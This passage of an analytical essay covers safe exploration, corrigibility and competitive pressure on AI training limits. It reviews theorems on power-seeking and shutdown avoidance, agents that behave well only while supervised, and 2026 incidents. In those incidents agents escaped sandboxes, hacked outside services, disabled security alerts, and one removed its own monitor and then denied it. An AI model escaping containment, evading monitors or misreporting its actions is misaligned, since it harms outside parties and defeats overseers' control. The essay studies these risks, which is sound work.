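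Designers who want an agent to accept recall have to build that into its goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a way to turn any goal that places no value on its own preservation into a version that accepts updates. It also proves that, under a further condition, the new goal has an optimal policy that performs just as well on the original goal. A designer could combine such a goal with a returnability condition, so that the agent accepts recall and is able to return.

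### Reasons to widen the region

Most of these algorithms push the agent to widen its safe region, which conflicts with the claim that nothing inside a region rewards widening it. Murali and colleagues split their algorithm into two phases. In the first, the agent only tries to widen the region. It chooses expanders to measure, much as SafeMDP does, and if there are none, it measures wherever it is most uncertain. The agent pursues its reward only in the second phase, after uncertainty everywhere in the region has fallen below a chosen level.

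Shinde and colleagues define their safe set by repeating a one-step expansion until the set stops changing. Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER's bonus leads to expansion. Under SafeMDP's completeness theorem, confining the agent only delays its access to options.

A defender of confinement can reply that the designers chose this expansion and that it is limited to what the safety measure classes as safe. A measure that classed gaining power as unsafe would therefore permanently prevent the agent from gaining it. Designers can also limit the expansion further or omit it, though this makes the agent less useful. GoOSE expands the region only as far as a goal requires, and a region that engineers compute once need not grow at all.

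Removing the bonus may not be enough, though, because half of all goals at the fork make widening worthwhile without one. This incentive affects behaviour only when the agent's planning accounts for how its measurements will change what it may do. Many of today's algorithms don't plan this way. In the second stage of ActSafe, for example, the agent ignores how the safe set might grow.

The strength of option-seeking depends on how much the agent discounts later rewards. Suppose the measurement at the fork takes 10 steps and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A reward 10 steps later is worth about 90% as much, and the share of goals that favour measuring falls from 50% to 37%. If the measurement takes 100 steps, the share is about 2.5%.

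A large safe region also weakens the incentive to widen it. Suppose the region already contains 99 end states and the agent could open up 901 more. Without any delay, 90% of goals favour widening. But the best of 99 uniform rewards already averages 0.99, so there is little left to gain, and a delay of a single step at γ = 0.99 cuts the share to 33%. A designer could therefore reduce this incentive by making the region large. This depends on rewards having a maximum that the agent can nearly reach inside the region, so it fails for a goal that something outside would serve a thousand times better.

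### When operators lift the limit

Suppose the safe region works until the operators remove it. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, study what a trained agent might do in a new situation. They assume the agent learns a goal in training and that this goal comes from the training-compatible set, which contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in the states it visited was optimal.

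In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit what the agent had seen. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

Training doesn't constrain the rewards of states the agent never visits. A safe region keeps the agent out of more states, so in this respect it leaves the agent's goal less determined than free exploration would.

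Krakovna and Kramar's theorem concerns an agent in a new state that can either shut down or do something else. Suppose it can reach n states that it can keep revisiting. The proof works as follows:

1. Take a compatible goal that favours shutdown. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once but could collect the reward of a revisitable state many times. Shutdown must therefore have a higher reward than any of the n states.
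2. Swap the shutdown reward with the reward of one of these states. The new goal favours staying on.
3. The new goal fits the training data equally well, because the swap changes only rewards that the agent never encountered.
4. There are n possible swaps, so for each goal that favours shutdown there are n that favour avoiding it.

The agent therefore avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, which is half if n is 1 and 99% if n is 99.

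A state counts towards n only if the agent is patient enough. If the agent can stay in a state, it must be able to reach it within 22 steps when γ is 0.9, or within 459 steps when γ is 0.99. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. The last assumption is doubtful, since training may favour some compatible goals over others.

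The theorem also assumes that the agent can't get from the new state back to any state it visited in training. This fits an agent that its operators suddenly move to an unfamiliar setting. SafeMDP instead widens the region gradually and guarantees a way back, so familiar states always remain within reach and the theorem doesn't apply. Gradual widening also lets operators observe the agent in each new part of the region before they open the next, although no theorem guarantees that its good behaviour will continue.

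*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) raises the possibility that it isn't very hard to train systems not to seek power across a wide enough range of inputs, if people actively try. Evolution never tried to do this with humans. The paper still predicts that, by default, systems that plan strategically towards flawed objectives will tend somewhat towards seeking power. Confinement makes such training harder because it narrows the range of situations from which the agent can learn.

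The agent may also behave well inside the region for the wrong reason. A robot trained with a shield may never learn to avoid the actions that the shield corrects. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a more deliberate case, in which an agent with misaligned goals behaves as people want only while it expects supervisors to penalise anything else. Such an agent could keep behaving well as the region gradually widened and stop only when it concluded that supervision had ended. Its record inside the region would look the same as that of an agent whose good behaviour would last.

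## What growing capability does to the limits

An agent that behaves well only while it expects supervision can wait until its operators lift the limit. A more capable agent might find a way past a limit that is still in force. The argument that greater capability weakens limits rests on the claims that a safety certificate holds only if its model of the states, the actions and their effects is right, and that a more capable agent is more likely to find a place where that model is wrong.

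If both claims are true, a certificate can work for one agent and fail for a more capable one, even though the proof hasn't changed. An agent can cause this failure without wanting to escape, just by searching for high-reward actions and finding one that the safety check wrongly permits.

### Searching for an action that looks safe

Suppose a safety filter estimates the margin of each action an agent proposes and permits the action if the estimate is at least 0. The estimates have random errors that follow a bell curve. Suppose also that every action the agent is considering is unsafe, with a true margin three standard deviations of the error below 0. A single action of this kind has a 0.13% chance of looking safe. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N such actions looks safe is

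1 − (1 − 0.00135)^N.

| Actions the agent considers | Chance that at least one looks safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% |
| 10 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% |

The filter is equally accurate in every row, but the agent searches more widely. If unsafe shortcuts earn more reward than safe actions, an agent that picks the most rewarding permitted action will take a shortcut whenever the filter misses one.

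In practice, errors are rarely independent. A Gaussian process makes nearly the same error at neighbouring positions, so the filter is barely more likely to wrongly approve one of 1,000 slight variations on an action than the original. An agent therefore gains most from searching when it can generate very different actions.

A stricter filter can make up for a wider search. Raising the minimum estimate from 0 to 1.2 standard deviations cuts the chance that at least one unsafe action passes, among 1,000 actions, from 74% to 1.3%. A minimum of 2.6 standard deviations keeps that chance at about 1% even for a million actions. The necessary margin grows slowly because, under a bell curve, errors quickly become rarer as they get larger.

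SafeOpt's proof doesn't depend on the number of positions, because its error band has to cover all of them at once. If the band contains the true value everywhere, no unsafe position has a lower bound above the threshold, however many positions the agent searches. This is a good reply to the selection argument, but it only works if the model behind the band is right and the band is as wide as the proof requires, and engineers often use a narrower one.

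### Errors that the band doesn't cover

An error band covers only the uncertainty its model includes. If engineers left an effect out of the model, the band can be narrow where the prediction is wrong, and widening it by a fixed factor may not help.

Suppose a shield's model is wrong about one state–action pair in 10,000, and the errors are scattered at random. A simple robot that uses 50 different pairs over its working life has a 0.5% chance of using at least one that the model gets wrong. A more versatile robot that uses 20,000 has an 86% chance. Not every error leads to an accident, but the versatile robot depends on the model being right about many more pairs.

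Greater capability can also make an agent safer. In ActSafe and SOOPER, the agent uses the same world model to plan and to estimate a policy's risk. A better learner predicts more accurately, so it may recognise dangers that a worse one would miss. The argument that capability weakens limits is strongest when the agent keeps improving while the certificate's model stays the same, as with a shield that engineers compute once from a handwritten model. It also matters whether a better learner only predicts more accurately or can also take new kinds of action, which may have effects that nobody modelled.

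### An agent that has to try everything

The most extreme kind of search never rules anything out. Cohen, Catt and Hutter study it in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their environments never reset and don't need a list of states. The only restriction is that a computer could calculate their probabilities.

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in a given class, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position. Past mistakes don't count against the agent, so one stuck at the bottom of a crater can still meet this standard by getting as much reward as it can there.

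Their theorem is about events that the agent could bring about. An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least a certain probability ε. Unless the environment settles into giving near-maximal reward for ever, every event either happens or stops being accessible in this sense. The proof has four steps:

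1. Suppose the agent tries some plan only seven times, although the situation for it keeps recurring.
2. Imagine another environment that is identical except that an eighth try would bring maximal reward for ever. The agent has never made the eighth try, so it can't tell the two environments apart and behaves the same way in both.
3. In the imagined environment, the agent keeps passing up the best possible reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. An agent with the guarantee must therefore try every plan infinitely often.
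4. If a plan has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 0.

If each try carries at least a 0.1% chance (ε) of destroying the agent, it has at most a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tries and a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. The agent can avoid destruction only if it loses every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity before no such opportunity remained. They prove a slightly weaker version of this result for agents whose shortfall approaches zero only on average over time.

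"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" argues that exploration will remain dangerous as AI advances, because the proof doesn't depend on any weakness of the agent. But the proof applies to agents that are guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal, meaning that they eventually act as well as possible in any computable environment. To meet that guarantee, an agent has to keep exploring, which eventually gets it destroyed or incapacitated. A capable agent doesn't have to meet it. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring.

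Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives either 0 or 1. It may give 1 from the start, begin to do so at some unknown later time, or never do so. The agent initially believes there is a 25% chance that the second action gives 1 from the start and a 50% chance that it never will. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give 1 falls to about 1%. Another try then has an expected value below 0.46, so the agent stops taking the risk of checking, even though it may miss a better reward.

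### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Someone who already knows the dangers could explore on the agent's behalf. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. The mentor could be a person or another agent that people trust.

Mentee, a learning agent, has beliefs about the environment and about its mentor's policy. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn if the mentor acted for the next few steps. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of handing over control approaches zero. If Mentee discounts the distant future enough, its expected future reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same position.

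The test used a 10-by-10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to its mentor in about 7% of steps.

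Mentee's guarantee covers only its exploration. It may still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it wrongly concludes that a dangerous action is good. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) addresses this with an idealised agent that is pessimistic about what might happen. Its designers can make it as likely as they want that the agent never causes an unprecedented event of a given complexity. They don't have to define which events are bad, and the agent still does at least as well as its mentor. But the agent can run on a computer only if it considers a very simple set of models.

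A mentor could also watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the mentor can recognise those actions, because it interferes less. In a complex environment, though, the agent might propose a dangerous sequence of actions that the mentor would never have thought of, and the mentor might not see the danger. An engineer who has run a power plant safely for 20 years may not realise that an unfamiliar sequence of 40 commands would damage it. A more inventive agent is more likely to propose such a sequence.

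### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

An agent that asks for help too often is of little use, but one that asks too rarely may cause a disaster. Plaut, Zhu and Russell study this trade-off in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of avoiding it for the whole run is the product of these probabilities.

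For any agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often, there are cases in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could certainly avoid one. This happens because the mentor's policy may be so complicated that its answers in some situations don't tell the agent enough about what to do in others.

The prospects are better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. The rule "brake if the wall is closer than x metres" gives a class with a VC dimension of 1, because no choice of x makes a car brake at 20 metres but not at 10. For classes with a finite VC dimension, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that asks the mentor for help less and less often and,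 over a long enough run, comes as close as desired to the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe. They also assume the situations are random enough that no narrow group of them is too likely.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this result to agents that also have to earn reward. The paper begins with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. An agent with no further information can only guess. Either choice would satisfy asymptotic optimality, since nothing the agent does afterwards matters. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start, so the wrong choice counts against the agent for the rest of the run.

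Their agent works like this:

1. It predicts what the mentor would do in the current state.
2. It looks through the earlier states in which it asked for help because they were unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If the nearest of these states is within a distance ε, the agent takes the action.
4. Otherwise it asks, does what the mentor says and remembers the answer.

It also asks at random now and then to improve its predictions.

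Suppose ε is 0.1 metres and the mentor once told a car to brake 10 metres from a wall. At 9.95 metres, the car may brake without asking the mentor. But if it predicts that the mentor would keep driving, and the nearest place where the mentor did so is 15 metres from the wall, it has to ask. Whether a state counts as familiar therefore depends on the action.

This works because of an assumption called local generalisation, which says that an action the mentor chose in one state is nearly as good in a similar state. It resembles the Lipschitz rule in SafeOpt. Plaut and colleagues prove that, as the run gets longer, both the share of steps with a question and the average reward lost per step approach zero. After T steps, these averages shrink roughly in proportion to

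T^(−1/(2n + 2)),

where n is the number of variables that describe a state. Ignoring the constant factors, the formula gives the following:

| Variables n | Share of steps with a question after a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10% | 1 million |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |

The theorem gives upper limits on how often the agent asks for help, so the agent might ask much less often. But with ten variables, the theorem is of almost no practical use. The number of questions can also rise steeply with the range of states the agent visits. One part of the formula contains the greatest distance between visited states, raised to the power of the number of variables, so with ten variables, doubling that distance makes this part about 1,000 times as large. A more capable agent that takes on a wider range of work may therefore need far more help.

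Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It has to measure the distance between states perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and no such detector exists. The agent must also observe the whole state and know which class of policies includes the mentor's. An initial set of data would help, since the agent currently learns only by asking.

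Even if all these problems were solved, the agent would be guaranteed only to do about as well as its mentor. If the mentor doesn't understand a danger, the agent may copy the mistake.

### Doing nothing instead of asking

Some agents may not have a mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round, the agent either follows an existing policy or abstains, which always earns 0. Acting can earn at most 1, but its losses have no limit. The policy works well in familiar situations, and its reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar.

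The agent acts only inside a trusted region around familiar situations, and only where its data don't already show that acting is harmful. The size of the region depends on how long the agent will run and how much loss its designers can tolerate. If the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the agent's average loss per round, compared with the best choices, approaches zero. This result still allows some mistakes inside the region.

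Liaw and Plaut also prove that caution fails if every situation is unfamiliar. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 rounds, all equally far from anything it knows. In one possible world, acting earns 1 each time. In the other, a single action loses 999. If the two worlds are equally likely, an agent that never acts gives up 500 on average, and one that acts even once has an expected loss of at least 499.5. The agent can't find out which world it is in without acting.

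The method also works only if the agent can always safely do nothing. A car on a winding road can't, and a software agent may not be able to halfway through moving a database. Knowing when to stop is hard too. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests agents built on large language models, points out that an agent may discover a reason to stop only after it has begun using its tools. If it has already done something irreversible, noticing the problem doesn't help. The evaluation covers eight kinds of situation in which an agent should hold back, and it scores acting and abstaining together, so that agents can't do well by always refusing. In one task that called for restraint, leading models behaved in four different ways, only one of which counted as success. These agents therefore can't yet be relied on to judge when to stop, although the theory assumes they can.

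### Two readings of the OpenAI incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 September 2026, another OpenAI agent escaped a training sandbox that should have kept it off the internet. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) gives this date, while NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* misprints it as 2 September.

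One reading is that limits fail against capable agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the July incident a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can get around technical controls if the safeguards are inadequate. It also reports that reward hacks, which are unintended ways of earning reward, have become more complex as models become more capable. The September incident happened after OpenAI had strengthened its controls. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that when the company later set agents to attack its boundaries, they found previously unknown software flaws.

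The other reading is that nobody had formally verified these boundaries. OpenAI's public accounts describe security controls, monitoring and tests, but no model of everything the agents could do and no proof that they would stay within the boundaries. The failure in September was also partly an ordinary malfunction. Hindustan Times reports that a reviewer acknowledged an alert within three minutes, but the automatic stop didn't work as expected and it took more than two hours for someone to stop the run by hand.

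OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes a newer design with several layers of defence. The company tested these layers by having its strongest models attack them. Such tests can find weaknesses but can't show that none remain. If each escape attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, and another 1,000 would produce about ten escapes on average. The result also applies only to the agents tested, because a more capable agent may have a better chance on each attempt.

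The second reading is right that an escape from an unverified boundary doesn't disprove any of the theorems. The incidents also don't isolate the effect of capability, because nobody ran a controlled comparison with weaker agents behind the same boundaries. But they do support the claim that capable agents can find gaps that the people in charge have missed. A formal proof protects against this only if its assumptions, which people also have to choose, have no such gaps.

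### Whether software agents have a verified safe set

Published research on safe exploration doesn't appear to contain a verified safe set for a general software agent, one that can write and run programs, use the internet and work with many other systems. Doing nothing might be a safe seed in many cases. To expand from there, the agent would need a reliable measure of similarity between commands or a model of what each command does, and nobody has either for such a broad range of actions.

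More computing power wouldn't be enough to produce a complete model. A classic result in computer science shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program will ever perform a given action. A filter can still be safe if it blocks every program it can't prove harmless, but it will then also block many harmless programs.

Verification is more realistic for an agent with a few simple tools. Suppose a customer-service agent can only look up orders and issue refunds, and the refund tool allows at most 20 refunds a day, each for no more than $50. Then the agent can't pay out more than $1,000 a day, however cleverly it searches. Engineers could check the code that enforces these limits. They would also have to show that the agent has no other way to make a payment, which is much harder if it can run its own programs or reach other systems through the network.

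## What competition does to the limits

A cap on the refunds an agent can issue works only as long as the company keeps it. Developers can loosen any limit they set on their agents, and they have a reason to do so if the limit slows them down while their rivals manage without one.

### Who pays and who benefits

Limiting what an agent may do in training can reduce the data it learns from, lower its performance or delay its developer. An agent without live internet access can't learn from pages that nobody saved for it. A monitor that checks every action uses computing power that could have trained the agent further, and a pause delays training by weeks. Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter need not lower an agent's final performance, but their proof doesn't cover how long the training takes or what the filter costs to run.

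Much of the benefit of a tighter limit on exploration goes to outsiders. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A tighter limit would have protected those services as well as OpenAI, but OpenAI would have borne the burden.

Suppose a limit costs a developer $40 million and prevents $200 million of expected harm, of which $50 million would fall on the developer. Without rivals, the developer gains $10 million by keeping the limit. But if a rival trains without it, releases a better product and takes $30 million of the developer's business, the developer is $20 million worse off than if neither company had the limit. If both keep it, each is $10 million better off, but either could gain another $20 million by dropping it alone.

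### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) calculates how far competition of this kind can push developers. It models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).

The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 they don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. If μ is large, differences in capability mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting precautions.

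Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. They solve the model for three cases.

**No team knows any capabilities, including its own.** All teams then choose the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

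s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

When each team knows only its own capability, more capable teams take fewer risks. A team with capability c chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1.

**Every team knows all the capabilities.** The leader's safety level s now depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up. The runner-up could win by setting its own safety level just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore stays behind as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

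For μ = 2, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | Nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, less enmity always lowers the risk. More teams and more knowledge of capabilities usually raise it, but there are exceptions. With μ = 4, e = 0.5 and teams that know only their own capability, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public.

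In the model, there is a single race with one winner, and only the winner's AI can do harm. Training accidents don't fit this well, since any developer can cause one long before it finishes a product. The model also has no regulator and no agreements between teams, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could move teams away from the equilibrium.

They also assume that precautions only slow a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, replies that developers may need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. An agent that learns to cheat on its tests, for example, is a poor product as well as a hazard. The percentages in the table therefore don't estimate any real risk. The model is more useful for showing that what matters is how far a limit sets a team back compared with the gaps between rivals.

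### Loosening a limit with and without evidence

Limits can loosen for reasons other than competition. SafeOpt and its successors enlarge the safe set whenever new measurements certify more points as safe. This planned widening differs from erosion, which is loosening a limit without new evidence that doing so is safe.

Google's controller for cooling its data centres is an older example of planned widening. In 2016, it only recommended settings, which human operators checked and carried out. By 2018 it controlled the cooling directly, as Google's AI laboratory DeepMind described in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). The controller discarded actions it rated as low-confidence, a local system checked the rest against the operators' limits, and the operators could take back control at any time. The engineers kept its operating range narrow and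 planned to expand it as the technology matured. Energy savings rose from 12% to about 30% in nine months, which DeepMind attributed to more data.

Google had an easier decision than the developers of today's AI agents. The controller's settings and safe temperatures were numbers that operators already understood, and a mistake would mostly have hurt Google itself.

Safety policies for AI are harder to judge because companies expect to change them. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) compares companies' early commitments to the first version of a product, to be tried out and improved. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list and eventually resolve the open questions. On this view, changing a commitment doesn't necessarily mean breaking it, and the reason for the change matters.

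### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped this pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

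This change is the clearest case of erosion in the record. The new condition depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, which has no bearing on whether its model is dangerous. It resembles the race model's last case, in which a leader is only as cautious as its lead allows. Karnofsky's defence of early revision does little to justify it, because learning that a rival is close behind doesn't resolve any question about safety. Still, the change loosened a promise about future training and didn't in itself give any agent more access.

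### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training twice after its agents escaped. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. After the 20 September escape, OpenAI paused its frontier training again and resumed on 1 October.

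OpenAI returned to the race after only 11 days, but with tighter limits. According to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*, it abandoned training of the model that had escaped and now requires a simulated attack on its defences before every frontier training run.

OpenAI's frontier models now train in an "offline world" of saved web pages, where they can still practise searching and using applications. The September agent escaped from this offline world through a configuration error. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says the agents it set to attack its defences during the pause found ways out of virtual machines, which are supposed to isolate programs from the computer they run on. It says they also found a way for agents on the same hardware to communicate secretly.

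Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI had kept some outside connections in its offline training environment for measurements, logs and authentication, and that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services. OpenAI then fixed software and restricted the network further. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* adds that the company considers complete isolation unfeasible for now.

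This was new evidence, so the resumption doesn't meet the definition of erosion. The evidence came almost entirely from OpenAI, though, and OpenAI claims only that its agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from the monitors, which is a weaker claim than that they found no route.

There are also reasons to doubt the monitors. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Clubic describes two incidents in early October, after training had resumed,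 involving agents doing programming work inside OpenAI. One agent turned off alerts to the security team, and the other removed its own monitor and then denied it.

At about the same time, Anthropic cut live internet access across its internal evaluations after finding that its Claude models had exploited flaws in real websites during evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* says the restriction will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic is also fixing or removing training environments that reward models for getting around restrictions on their tools.

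Two close rivals tightened the same kind of limit within about two weeks of each other, which the simple argument about competition would not predict. One explanation is that the incidents had made loose limits more damaging to the developers themselves. OpenAI had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and Anthropic briefed the White House. In the earlier example, if the developer's own share of the harm rises from $50 million to $90 million, the developer gains by keeping the limit even if its rival has none.

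The same reasoning suggests that limits may loosen again as the incidents fade from memory. Business Standard reports that OpenAI will block internet access until it feels it has adequate safeguards. If it reopens access without first naming a test the safeguards must pass, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it is widening the limits as planned or letting them erode.

### What offline training costs

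There appears to be no published measure of how much capability a model loses by training offline. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) says it is still unknown how well offline training works compared with training on the live internet. A saved page doesn't respond to an agent as a real website does, unless someone builds a simulation of the site. The most important figure for the argument about competition would be how much this difference affects the finished model.

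The nearest published figure is OpenAI's estimate that its monitors add roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models they monitor. With a fixed amount of computing, a developer could run about 17% fewer steps with monitoring than without it. If progress were proportional to those steps, a year of monitored training would yield about as much progress as ten months without monitoring. This is only a rough guide, because the added computing varies widely between tasks and other things also limit progress.

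Finding the gaps was expensive too. TechCentral.ie reports that OpenAI's agents used hundreds of billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) trying to break out. OpenAI says its stronger security has caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research but doesn't give a total.

Complete separation from the internet would probably be more burdensome. According to UNN, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler says research teams would practically have to work inside the data centres. He doubts the security benefit would justify this for a company that did it alone. OpenAI chose a less drastic approach in which its researchers still run experiments remotely while its models work offline.

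### Anthropic's six-week delay

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. In Part 2, on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic's next flagship model would start pre-training in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. During pre-training, the first stage, a model learns from a large body of data and doesn't yet act in an environment. The delay therefore doesn't limit exploration directly, but it does test whether a leading company will give up time for safety.

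Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic is using the time to improve its security and the model's alignment. It has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and related teams, and more than 100 other employees will follow. To protect sensitive models from theft, it now trains them on isolated computers. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the lost time.

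WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. A delay also loses more progress when development is faster. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay loses as much progress on such tasks as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

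Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check any of this, since they never saw the original date and won't see when pre-training starts. Anthropic alone also decides when the model is safe enough to proceed. The company's October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month and warned that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. The company also listed the delay as a business risk, which suggests that it did set the company back.

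Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close for an unrelated reason. The rise is therefore only weak evidence that investors saw little cost in the six weeks, or even some benefit.

Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by early December. Both companies have therefore accepted disadvantages in training while still competing for customers.

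Anthropic has also adopted a rule that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety, security and compliance work is exempt. Like a safe seed, the rule restricts what a new agent may do while its developer knows little about it. But Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety.

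### From promises to law

Amodei argues in Part 2 that voluntary measures can't ensure that every company complies, and that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". His proposed law would require companies to assess risks before every training run and before release. It could also block the training of models above certain capability levels unless their safeguards had improved to match. A developer that skipped the safeguards would then gain nothing from its lower costs, provided the law applied to all its rivals and was enforced.

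Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shares the concern about rivals. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement a few hours after Amodei's essay. They want the industry to agree on safety rules so that cautious companies don't lose out to those that ignore the risks. Under their plan, a company would have to show that it had protected itself against the risks of each capability level before moving to the next. UA.News notes that they don't explain what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI had been clearer in September, when it called for mandatory national regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

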